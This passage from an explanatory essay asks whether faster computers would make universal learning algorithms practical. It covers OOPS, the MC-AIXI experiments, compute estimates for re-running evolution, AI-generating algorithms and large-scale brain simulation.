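Knowing something about the solution helps far more than faster hardware, because each bit that this knowledge removes from the solution's code halves the search time. Saving 20 bits makes the search 1,048,576 times faster, which would take 34 years of hardware progress at 1.5 times a year. In an example from Achille and Soatto, a hint containing 10 useful bits, which might take only a few words, makes the search about 1,024 times faster, reducing a 17-hour search to one minute.

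A library of routines from earlier tasks can save much more. Suppose the library holds 1,024 routines, so 10 bits are enough to name one, and each routine would take 100 bits to write out in full. A program that uses three of them becomes 270 bits shorter. Hardware improvements would take about 460 years to give the same speed-up.

Adding a library of routines shortens some programs but lengthens others. If every instruction needs an extra bit to indicate whether it comes from the library, a 40-instruction program that uses no library routines becomes 40 bits longer, and the search for it takes about a trillion times as long. A designer can avoid most of this slowdown by keeping the old language as an option and using the first bit of each program to indicate which language it is in. An unhelpful library then slows the search by at most a factor of two.

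Using knowledge also takes computing time. If a learned model saves 20 bits by proposing better candidates but needs 1,000 times as much work for each one, the extra work cancels 10 of those bits.

Achille and Soatto show that the most a learner can save by using past data equals the information that the data share with the solution. If the data and the new task come independently from the same source, this can't exceed the length of the shortest program that describes the source. Someone who learns from a source with a 50-bit description can therefore save at most about 50 bits, no matter how many examples they collect. Human text seems to be much richer, since the information that one stretch of text shares with the next grows roughly as the 0.8th power of its length, with no known ceiling. These results assume that a computer can check solutions, and they are upper limits, so a real learner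 may gain much less from its data.

### Are most problems large enough?

In his reply to Chalmers, Schmidhuber argued that most problems are large enough to make the constant slowdown negligible. This is true in the sense that only finitely many inputs are smaller than any given size and infinitely many are larger, so an additive constant eventually stops mattering. The argument has to rely on Hutter's HSEARCH, because the constant in Levin search multiplies the whole running time instead of adding to it.

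HSEARCH has a start-up overhead of about 40·2^(L+1)·L² steps, where L is the length of the proof in bits. For this overhead to be negligible, the fast program itself must run for more steps than that, and the hardware must be able to finish the run. A supercomputer could complete the start-up steps within a year only if L is at most 66 bits, so the whole proof would have to fit into eight characters. Lloyd's computer would raise the limit to 173 bits, or about 21 characters.

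With a 1,000-bit proof, the start-up cost is around 10^309 steps. A linear program would need an input of about 10^309 items to run that long, and a cubic one would need about 10^103. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If the fastest program takes 2^n steps, it would run that long on an input of about 1,030 switches. Inputs of that size are common, but even the fastest program could never finish on them. So Schmidhuber's claim is mathematically true for most problems, but it holds for almost no problem that anyone could solve.

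Hutter ended his paper by asking whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs usually leads to programs that are slow on inputs of practical size. He thought his own examples suggested so, but said this might be due to "our inability to do better". One of his ideas for shrinking the constants was to use special forms of proof that a computer can check exponentially faster. But faster checking would reduce only the factor L², which is a million for a 1,000-bit proof, and there would still be about 10^301 proofs to go through.

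A supercomputer could find a 1,000-bit proof only if the search used a code that made the proof more than 930 bits shorter. Schmidhuber's proposal to reuse solutions to earlier tasks is an attempt to find such codes. Finding them is a software problem, as Chalmers maintained. The amount of hardware mainly determines how many of the last few dozen bits a search can cover by brute force.

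## What happened when universal learners were scaled down and run?

In 2002, Schmidhuber tested his Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) on an ordinary desktop computer. OOPS is a version of Levin search that works through a series of tasks and keeps the solutions it finds so that it can reuse them. In 2010, a group that included Hutter built an agent modelled on AIXI and tested it on mazes and simple games. OOPS searches through all programs in principle, but in practice it can reach only short ones. The AIXI-based agent is fast enough to use because it considers a much smaller class of hypotheses.

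### How OOPS searches

OOPS writes programs one instruction at a time and runs them as it writes. When a program reaches the end of what has been written, OOPS tries each possible next instruction. A program's probability is the product of its instructions' probabilities. With 73 equally likely instructions, each one added divides the program's probability by 73, which is like adding 6.2 bits to its length. As in Levin search, a program's share of the running time equals its probability. Once a program has used up its share, OOPS undoes all the program's changes to memory, returns to the most recent point with untried instructions, and continues from there.

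When OOPS finds a program that solves the current task, it stores the program permanently. Later programs can run it or edit a copy of it. While OOPS is still writing a later program, that program can also make the stored program's instructions more probable in the part not yet written. This changes the search, because OOPS spends more time on more probable programs.

OOPS searches for a single program that solves every task in the series so far. It spends half its time on extensions of its latest successful program, which it tests only on the new task, because on earlier tasks the program finishes before it reaches the added instructions. It spends the other half on entirely new programs, which have to solve all the tasks.

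If a program with probability P solves the tasks in k steps, OOPS finds a solution within about 8k/P steps. The factor of 8 comes from three doublings: splitting the time in half, starting with a small time limit and repeatedly doubling it, and undoing the changes to memory. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, argues that this is a more practical kind of optimality than Levin's or Hutter's, because it doesn't ignore huge constants. But 1/P can itself be huge. The guarantee only covers how efficiently OOPS uses its initial probabilities, so a search with poor ones will still be slow.

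### The Towers of Hanoi

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, arranged by size with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks, so programs that search through sequences of moves soon fail as disks are added. Schmidhuber reports that planning software of the time tended to fail beyond 15 disks, and that earlier learning systems had managed three to five.

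A short program can nevertheless solve the puzzle for any number of disks. To move n disks, it moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. It handles each smaller stack by calling itself.

When Schmidhuber gave OOPS only the Hanoi puzzle, it did not get beyond three disks in a week. He therefore trained it first on an easier series of tasks: writing n 1s followed by n 2s, for n from 1 to 30. Like the Hanoi puzzle, this has a recursive solution, which is to write a 1, do the same for n − 1, then write a 2.

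| Task | Time since the start | What OOPS found |
|---|---|---|
| One 1 and one 2 | Under a second | A program that works only in this case |
| Up to five of each | About an hour | A long patchwork of extensions |
| Up to six of each | About 7 hours | A new five-instruction program that works for every n |
| Up to 30 of each | 20 milliseconds later | The same program |
| Hanoi, two disks | Over a day | An odd program that works for one and two disks |
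| Hanoi, three disks | About 3 days | A new ten-instruction program that works for any number |
| Hanoi, up to 30 disks | About 4 days | The same program |

In both series, OOPS found the general solution once finding a new program took less time than finding another addition to the old one. It found a general program only because that program was short enough to come up before any special-purpose one that solved the same tasks. In all, OOPS tried about 94 billion partial programs. Much of the last day went into moving disks, since the 30-disk puzzle alone took 33 billion steps.

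### What the earlier solution contributed

The Hanoi program reuses instructions from the program for 1s and 2s without running that program. Its first three instructions raise the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier program, and the other seven build the Hanoi solution. Four of those seven start, call and finish a procedure that calls itself. The earlier program also used these four, so the probability of each rose from 1 in 511 to about 1 in 12.

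As a result, the ten-instruction program had a probability of 9.3 × 10^-11. Without the boost, the seven essential instructions alone would have had a probability of 4.5 × 10^-14, about 2,000 times lower. Schmidhuber estimates that the boost made the search about 1,000 times faster, cutting it from several years to a few days. A factor of 2,000 is equivalent to shortening the solution by 11 bits. Hardware that gets 1.5 times faster each year would take about 19 years to give a 2,000-fold speed-up.

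So reuse can work, but the experiment is weak evidence that it works in general. Schmidhuber chose the training tasks himself in the hope that they would help with Hanoi. He also gave OOPS special instructions for moving a disk and for swapping the roles of the pegs, and made them easier to select. As he acknowledged, people can easily supply much stronger hints. For example, removing every instruction that the Hanoi solution doesn't need would have raised the solution's probability to about 1.2 × 10^-6, roughly 13,000 times what OOPS achieved through reuse. OOPS could then have solved the ten-disk puzzle within an hour without any training.

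Reuse also failed in one part of the experiment, where the solutions OOPS had found for smaller n didn't help it find the general program for 1s and 2s. Schmidhuber lists further limitations. OOPS can't invent easier tasks to practise on, and a badly chosen series of tasks can take longer than attempting the final task directly. As OOPS stores more programs, it needs longer instructions to pick out the useful one. And because the search has to undo whatever a failed program did, it suits simulations better than physical robots.

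### OOPS on faster computers

Schmidhuber expected computers to become a thousand times faster every decade for the same price, and so a billion times faster within 30 years. OOPS could then learn to solve the 20-disk puzzle within a day, without training tasks or boosted instructions. If computers instead become 1.5 times faster each year, the improvement is 58-fold per decade and about 190,000-fold over 30 years.

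By the same calculation, computing became about 17,000 times cheaper between 2002 and 2026. That is enough to search for programs 14 bits longer, or a little over two more instructions in OOPS's language. A search for the Hanoi solution that would have taken several years in 2002 would now take a few hours, so OOPS could probably find it today without practising on 1s and 2s. But if another task needed a program ten instructions longer and earlier solutions didn't help, the search would not be practical for about another century.

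Like Levin search, OOPS can't control an agent by itself. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber outlined an agent made of two OOPS searches, one for programs that predict what will happen and one for programs that choose actions. The group that built an agent from AIXI did not search through programs at all.

### Replacing all programs with context trees

Researchers had already used brute force to run versions of AIXI in tiny settings, such as repeated games in which each player has two possible moves. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) replaced both computationally demanding parts of AIXI, the sum over all programs and the search through all possible futures, to build an agent that could handle larger problems.

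In place of programs, their agent uses context trees. A context tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. A simple tree might look only at the last bit and keep two tallies, one of what has followed a 0 and one of what has followed a 1. A more complicated tree might look one bit further back if the last bit was a 0, and stop there if it was a 1. If a tally contains a zeros and b ones, the tree gives the next bit this probability of being a 1:

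(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

After four 1s and no 0s, for example, the probability is 4.5/5, or 90%.

The agent doesn't know which tree is right, so it averages the predictions of all trees up to a maximum depth and gives simpler trees more weight, much as Solomonoff induction does with programs. If the maximum depth is one bit, there are two trees, one that ignores the past and one that uses the last bit, and each starts with a weight of ½. Suppose the agent sees a 0 and then 10101010. The first tree gives those eight bits a probability of about 0.001 and the second gives them about 0.075, so the second tree ends up with 98.6% of the weight. For the next bit, the second tree gives a 1 a probability of 90% and the first gives it 50%, so the weighted average is 89%.

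The number of trees grows extremely fast. There are 26 trees that look back at most three bits and 458,330 that look back at most five. But the agent doesn't have to go through them one at a time, because different trees contain the same tallies. At every point in the largest tree, the method calculates

P = ½ × (probability from the tally here) + ½ × (P one bit further back, after a 0) × (P one bit further back, after a 1)

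The first half of the formula covers the trees that stop at this point, and the second half covers those that continue. The value at the top of the tree is the exact weighted average over every tree. After each new bit, the agent recalculates only the values along one path, so updating a tree 96 bits deep takes about 96 steps. Data compression researchers developed the general method, called context tree weighting, in the 1990s. Veness and colleagues adapted it so that the agent uses its own actions as context but doesn't try to predict them. They also used a separate tree for each bit of an observation.

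This shortcut works only because the hypotheses are simple and similar enough to share tallies that a computer can update together. Arbitrary programs don't share such tallies. A context tree can't do arithmetic or keep a running count that depends on events further back than its maximum depth. The guarantees are therefore limited to environments that depend only on a fixed number of recent steps and whose rules never change. In these environments, the agent's total squared prediction error grows no faster than the logarithm of its experience. Veness and colleagues also argue, without a fully rigorous proof, that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible if the agent can recover from every mistake.

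### Replacing full planning with samples

To plan, the agent uses its trees to simulate a limited number of possible futures. It starts each simulation from the present, picks an action, draws a perception at random according to the trees' probabilities, picks another action, and so on up to a fixed number of steps. At a point it has visited before, it picks the action a with the highest value of

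(average total reward after a) + C·√(log T / Tₐ)

Here T is the number of simulations that have reached this point, Tₐ is the number that then took action a, and C is a constant set by the designer. The method scales the average reward to between 0 and 1. The second term is large for actions that few simulations have tried, so the agent still tries them while concentrating on promising ones. In situations it hasn't simulated before, it picks actions at random. When time runs out, the agent performs whichever first action has the best average reward. As the number of simulations grows, the result converges to that of full planning.

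The largest test was a version of the arcade game Pac-Man, with four actions and 65,536 possible observations. Considering every possible future four steps ahead would have meant examining about 5 × 10^21 of them, even without counting different rewards, but the agent simulated only 500.

MC-AIXI, the scaled-down version of AIXI, still had too little computing power to plan as AIXI does. It planned only 2 to 12 steps ahead, depending on the task, which is often too few to reveal the benefit of exploring. Veness and colleagues therefore made it take random actions while it was learning, which AIXI doesn't need to do, and gradually reduced how often it did so.

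### The test results

Besides Pac-Man, there were eight small tasks. In the tiger problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent earns 10 points for opening the door with the gold and loses 100 for opening the one with the tiger. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and gives the tiger's correct position 85% of the time. In the extended version, the agent starts in a chair, can hear the tiger only while seated and must stand up to open a door. Three other tasks are mazes in which the agent can't see exactly where it is. The remaining three are tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moves at random, poker with a deck of three cards, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random.

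The table shows the resources the agent needed to perform at or near its best on an eight-core workstation. The last column shows the scores of a simpler agent that uses the same trees and simulates the same number of futures, but compares only the possible first actions and picks all later ones at random.

| Task | Steps of experience | Simulations per decision | Time per decision | Average reward per step | Average reward with simpler planning |
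|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell corridor | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
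| Three-card poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Veness and colleagues report that the agent approaches the optimum on all eight tasks. In poker, no player in its position can average more than 1/18 of a point per round against a perfect opponent. That is about 0.056, which rounds to the agent's score. The optimum for two of the other tasks can be calculated by hand. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper once to beat the repeated rock. This averages exactly 0.25. In the tiger problem, the best rule is to wait until the agent has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other, then open the other door. This averages about 1.08 points per step, so the agent's 1.12 reflects optimal play and a little luck.

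The more elaborate planning made a large difference only in the extended tiger problem, where the agent has to listen, stand up and open a door in the right order. It made a smaller difference in rock-paper-scissors, and on the other tasks the two planners scored almost the same. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their modest choice of tasks, in which learning an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead.

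Veness and colleagues also compared the agent with two earlier general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, which also build trees from past experience. The new agent did at least as well as both on every task where they could be compared. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and it couldn't play tic-tac-toe in a reasonable time because it has to go through every possible perception at each step. U-Tree did well on most tasks, but its statistical tests were so slow that training for 50,000 steps could take two days. The U-Tree comparison is a little less certain because no public version existed, so the researchers wrote and tuned their own. Both earlier learners needed less computation to choose an action on the small tasks, since they don't simulate futures.

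### More experience and more search

To test the effect of extra computing, Veness and colleagues fixed what the agent had learned and varied the number of simulations it ran per decision. About 1,000 simulations were enough for good performance on most of the small tasks. Performance on the two tiger problems kept improving beyond that, because they need more planning.

In Pac-Man, the agent's score rose with both experience and the number of simulations. The game has about 10^60 possible states, and this version hides most of the maze. The agent receives 16 bits that tell it about adjacent walls, food and ghosts in its line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill is active. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts. But it didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food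 or ghosts in sight. The limited depth of its trees may explain the erratic behavior. Each step of the game takes 26 bits, including the action and reward, so the trees' 96 bits cover fewer than four steps.

Faster hardware would remove most of the waiting in these experiments. If computing power per dollar grew by a factor of 1.5 a year after 2010, a decision in the tiger problem that took 10.6 seconds then would take about 16 milliseconds in 2026 on hardware of the same price. The simulations can also run in parallel, and a prototype gave promising results on four to eight processor cores.

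The amount of experience the agent needs is harder to reduce. It needed up to five million rounds to learn near-optimal play in poker with three cards. A faster computer can simulate those rounds more quickly, but five million rounds against a person who plays one a minute would take nine and a half years.

### Would a century of faster computers help?

In an online discussion of this question, a user who had tested the program said it worked only on toy problems with carefully prepared data, where it recognised the simplest patterns. He thought that even 100 years of Moore's law would not enable it to distinguish between the faces in two JPEG images.

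Veness replied that a century of faster computers would significantly improve even the existing agent, but he agreed about the images. He wrote that with a reasonable amount of data, the agent can exploit only very simple structure, and where there is none, it does little better than learning by rote. He said more computing power would never bring it close to Solomonoff induction. He expected future versions to generalise better on some kinds of data, but thought progress would be slow and the next version would still be limited to toy problems.

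Both were right, because the agent is limited both by computing speed and by how many contexts it has to learn. Faster computers allow more simulations and deeper trees, and the time needed to update a tree grows only in proportion to its depth. A century of progress at 1.5 times a year would allow trees deep enough to cover an entire photograph. (In an uncompressed greyscale image, 96 bits cover only 12 pixels.) But each additional bit of depth can double the number of contexts, and the agent has to learn separately what follows each one. At a depth of 40 bits there are about a trillion. Moving a face slightly to one side changes nearly all the contexts, so what the agent learned from one picture hardly helps with the next. JPEG compression makes this worse, because a small change in the picture can alter many of the bits that follow.

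The scaled-down agent, which uses context trees, runs on a workstation, but it needs an impossible amount of data for anything as complicated as a photograph. AIXI, which needs an impossible amount of computing, can learn from little data. For example, a short program that recognises a shape wherever it appears would be one simple hypothesis for AIXI, but a context tree that did the same would be astronomically large.

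Veness and colleagues suggested several ways to enlarge the class of hypotheses. A designer can average the context trees with any other group of models, and the combination will predict almost as well as the better of the two. The trees could also ask yes-or-no questions about the whole history instead of reading the latest bits, or predict whole pixels or letters instead of single bits. All these changes would let the agent learn more from the same data, but even with a faster computer, somebody has to work out which models or questions to add.

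## Could computers repeat evolution or simulate a brain?

Both OOPS and the AIXI-based agent depended on people to choose helpful training tasks or a suitable class of models. Evolution produced the human brain without that kind of help, because it needs only variation, inheritance and selection. This suggests that we could get a general learner without first understanding intelligence, either by running evolution again inside a computer or by copying a brain neuron by neuron.

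Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments based on evolution. The first is that intelligence can't be extremely hard to design if a blind process produced it, so engineers will probably find a way to do it. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. The second argument, unlike the first, is mainly about hardware. It is that a fast enough computer running an evolutionary algorithm might do as much searching as natural selection did and get a similar result. Such an algorithm tests a population of candidate programs, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats.

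Repeating evolution would be very different from searching through all programs. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Even 10^40 trials would only be enough to try every string of about 133 bits, or 66 letters of DNA. Evolution got much further because many small changes were useful in themselves, so later generations could build on them. Repeating it would therefore take a fixed but very large amount of computation.

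### Counting the operations

Shulman and Bostrom leave out everything before the first nervous systems, since engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. The expensive part of an evolutionary algorithm is usually testing the candidates, which here means letting each brain develop, learn and behave. They therefore count neurons:

1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, that makes 10^24. This is generous, because most insects are smaller.
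2. Other animals might raise the total to 10^25. Humans before the invention of farming contributed less than 10^18.
3. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOPs per simulated second, so all the neurons together take 10^28.
4. A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, which brings the total to 3 × 10^44 FLOPs.

Simulating a neuron could take far more or less computation, depending on the level of detail. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane, takes 1.2 million FLOPs per second for each neuron. Dividing each neuron into many compartments multiplies this by another 1,000 to 10,000. Models that treat groups of neurons as a unit need 100 to 1,000 times less computation than a simple model of individual neurons.

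Shulman and Bostrom write that a computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOPs per second to repeat evolution within a year. Their inputs give the same upper figure, but a lower figure of about 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16, and they assumed a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years. A century of improvement at that rate would almost reach 10^31, but would fall about a thousandfold short of 10^34.

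A later estimate comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a long draft report on when people could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. One of her six yardsticks, the evolution anchor, is the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. She assumes that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she puts at 10^4 FLOPs per second. With 10^21 such animals alive at a time, and about 10^16 seconds since neurons appeared, the total is

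10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOPs

Today's seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOPs per second each, would nearly match the computation of all those worms. But the human population has been this large for only a tiny part of the period.

### How far away is 10^41?

Training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, which is among the largest public estimates for a training run. Cotra's total is 200 trillion times larger. If computing per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, in about 81 years a run of that size would cost as much as Grok 4's did. The Colossus 2 data centre, running at its peak speed, would take about two trillion years to complete it.

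*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports John Crox's finding that Cotra had underestimated how fast effective compute grows. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, the gap would close in about 14 years, but most of that growth doesn't make it cheaper to simulate a worm.

Energy is the more serious physical obstacle. The ultimate limit on speed would not prevent a computation of 10^41 FLOPs, which Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would finish in less than a billionth of a second. But at the efficiency of an H100 chip, it would use as much electricity as the world now generates in about 650 million years. Even at Landauer's limit, ordinary irreversible circuits would need about 6,500 years' worth. Without reversible computers, a simulation would have to leave out most of what happened.

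### The cost of an environment

Both estimates count only brains. A simulation would also have to include the animals' bodies and the world they live in. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects estimates of how much computation this would add. Nuño Sempere suggested two reference points, the computer game Minecraft and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere. Running either for a billion years would take between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOPs, which is negligible next to 10^41.

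That figure is for a single shared world, though, and no Minecraft world could hold 10^21 animals. If every worm had its own world, at 5 × 10^11 FLOPs per second each, simulating the environments would take 50 million times as much computation as simulating the brains. At the other extreme, a blogger estimated that simulating every atom in living things and their surroundings would take 10^60 FLOPs. Ahuja and Schmidt think even this is too low, because it allows only one operation per atom per second.

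Ege Erdil instead treated the whole Earth as a computer powered by the Sun. He started from Landauer's limit, roughly adjusted for inefficiency, and got 10^45 FLOPs over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a human brain, which lowered the figure to 6 × 10^40. They also point out that the method has a weakness, because simulating a process may take far more energy than the process itself does.

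Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature. An artificial world could be much simpler and reward abstract reasoning directly. Nobody knows how simple it can be before evolution produces tricks that work only in that world instead of general abilities. Using robots in the real world would avoid the need to simulate an environment, but the robots would have to live at normal speed, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

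### Was evolution lucky?

Intelligence may evolve on only one planet in 10^1000, and that planet's inhabitants would still find that evolution had produced them. This is an observation selection effect, because people can only observe a history that led to people. If intelligence is that rare, a computer that repeated evolution once would almost certainly fail to produce it.

People disagree about how strongly our existence suggests that intelligence evolves easily. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Every member of that group comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved on Earth doesn't show that this was easy. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. This makes it overwhelmingly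 likely that intelligence evolves easily, since it would then appear on many more planets. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence, so they also look at the history of life.

Octopuses, crows and elephants all have good memories and use tools. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, so these abilities evolved more than once from a very simple nervous system and probably didn't require extraordinary luck. But nervous systems themselves may have required it, and no other surviving lineage has reached human-level intelligence. An octopus brain might also work in a way that evolution couldn't have extended much further.

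Timing provides more evidence. Suppose that evolution had to complete n steps in order, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. Among the planets where all n steps happen in time, the share that complete them within a fraction f of the habitable period is about

fⁿ

Intelligent life appeared on Earth after about 4.5 billion years, and the planet may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so evolution took about 80% of the available time. If intelligence requires seven very improbable steps, 21% of the planets where it evolves would produce it as early as Earth did. With 100 steps, the share would be about three in ten billion. Evolution therefore probably didn't depend on hundreds of such steps. But this doesn't limit how improbable each step was, and a single one could have been improbable enough to make repeating evolution on a computer hopeless.

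Erdil estimated that correcting for luck might multiply the computation required by up to a million. He also argued that no correction may be needed if the important abilities all appeared within the last ten million years, because very improbable steps should be spaced much further apart. The table shows how long someone would have to wait, for each total, to run the simulation for what it cost to train Grok 4, if hardware could keep improving for that long.

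| Estimate | Total FLOPs | Wait at 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 | 81 years |
| Shulman and Bostrom, with simple neurons | 3 × 10^44 | 101 years |
| Erdil's estimate from the Earth's energy | 10^45 | 104 years |
| Cotra's total with Erdil's maximum correction for luck | 10^47 | 115 years |
| Every atom, at one operation per second | 10^60 | 189 years |

### Shortcuts

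An engineer wouldn't have to copy evolution's inefficiencies. Natural selection favored survival and reproduction, so much of it acted on traits such as resistance to parasites. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Cotra adds that population sizes depended on the available food and space, and were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. An animal's survival also depended partly on chance, whereas an engineer could test the desired abilities directly.

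Shulman and Bostrom thought such improvements could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they couldn't say whether by 5, 10 or 25. Fitting Cotra's 10^41 FLOPs into a year on Colossus 2 at peak speed would require a reduction of about 12 orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that shortcuts could reduce the computation enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to work.

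Cotra was more optimistic about the total. She thought it about 90% likely that computation in the range of her evolution anchor, or less, would be enough to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Part of her evidence was AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Its training took about 10^23 FLOPs, which on her figures is less than one second of evolution, and at that point evolution had produced only something like a tiny jellyfish.

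But AlphaStar was a neural network that first learned by imitating recorded human games, and its training calculated how to adjust each weight instead of trying random changes as evolution does. The largest reductions in computation seem to come from replacing evolution with a better method. This supports the view that intelligence isn't impossibly hard to engineer, but gives little support to the idea that evolutionary algorithms need only faster computers to produce it.

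### Clune's algorithms that generate AI

In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed a compromise between copying evolution and designing an AI by hand. An AI-generating algorithm would search for a general AI. It would have three parts: one to discover the neural network's structure, one to discover the rules by which it learns, and one to keep inventing suitable training environments. Clune argued that researchers had repeatedly replaced hand-designed parts of machine-learning systems with learned ones, and should expect the same for the learning algorithm.

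He treated evolution on Earth as proof that such a process can work. He accepted that his approach would need a lot of computing, but expected it to need far less than evolution did, because researchers could leave out most of biology and use more efficient methods where they had them. He thought either his approach or the conventional one might reach general AI first.

Work on training environments has produced the clearest demonstrations. In POET, which Clune and colleagues also published in 2019, a program generated obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers while improving the walkers. It kept courses that were neither too easy nor too hard, and sometimes moved a walker from one course to another. Some walkers learned to cross courses that the researchers couldn't solve by training walkers on them directly. But all the courses were variations on rough ground, gaps and stumps, so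 the walkers learned only to walk.

Later systems have started from language models. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune helped develop, keeps an archive of its earlier versions and builds on them, much as evolution does. But a commercial language model generates each change. That model was trained on huge amounts of human writing and code, so the search began with much of what evolution and human culture had produced. Nobody has shown that an AI-generating algorithm can produce a general learner without that head start.

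### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

Copying a brain would avoid the search. It would require knowing how the neurons connect, how each one responds and how the connections change, but not why the result is intelligent. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into recording the activity of neurons, mapping their wiring and simulating them. Faster computers help most directly with the simulation.

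In November 2025, Japanese researchers and the Allen Institute in Seattle presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, and contained about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, the connections between neurons. The model has 86 connected brain regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo, which co-led the project.

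Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire (2025) that the model represents each neuron as a branching tree with hundreds of compartments. The project page for Neulite, the simulation software, describes the neurons as "perisomatic", meaning that the most complicated electrical behaviour is confined to the area around the cell body. Simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds. Arkhipov said that such detailed simulations, even much smaller ones, are often thousands of times slower than real time. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) cites a model of part of the rat cortex that needs about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes of activity, making it about 864 times slower than real time.

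The simulated cortex didn't learn anything, because its connections couldn't change with experience. Arkhipov listed this ability among the things still missing. The model also left out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond, and lacked very detailed sensory input. The researchers built it to study questions such as how seizures spread, and it doesn't yet show that a simulated cortex can work as a general learner.

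Other simulations are faster or larger. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes a standard test circuit of about 77,000 neurons, which specialised hardware has simulated 20 times faster than real time. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses. It also cites an earlier model, run on 14,012 graphics chips, that had 47.8 trillion synapses and 86 billion neurons, as many neurons as a human brain. Cotra estimates that the human brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, so simulations have reached the lower end of that range, though matching the brain's size doesn't make a model behave like one.

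### Is the problem speed or data?

If speed were the only obstacle and hardware improved 1.5-fold a year, a simulation of the mouse cortex could run in real time at the same cost in less than nine years. The human cortex has about 21 billion neurons. If the running time grew in proportion, Fugaku would simulate it about 75,000 times slower than real time, and closing that gap would take about 28 years of hardware progress at the same rate. The machine would also need enough memory. Arkhipov thinks a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. Speed matters more if the simulation has to learn. A mouse takes about two months to grow up, and simulating those months at Fugaku's pace would take more than five years.

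It is harder to estimate how many years it would take to collect the missing data. The researchers assembled the mouse model from databases of cell types and connections because nobody had mapped every synapse in a mouse cortex. Arkhipov said that better models would need far more data than anyone has, and that running a brain model on a supercomputer doesn't make it complete or accurate.

Work on much smaller animals shows that speed isn't the only problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. The Fugaku simulation performed an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOPs per second, or about 26 billion per neuron for each simulated second. At that rate, the worm's entire nervous system would need less than 1% of the peak speed of one data-centre chip. Yet the model in *Mechanistic bridges* covers only a circuit for sensing and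 movement, connected to a simulated body. For the fruit fly, researchers have built a model of the whole brain from a map of about 50 million synapses, but with very simple neurons. A wiring map shows where the connections are, but it doesn't directly show how strong each one is or how experience changes it.

Faster computers can make up for some of the missing data. Researchers can guess unknown values, run the model, compare the result with recordings from real brains, and try again. *Mechanistic bridges* points out that detailed simulations are too slow to repeat many times. Trying 1,000 combinations of values in the rat model, at six days each, would take more than 16 years on one cluster. Better hardware would shorten that, but researchers would still need recordings that let them tell a good guess from a bad one.

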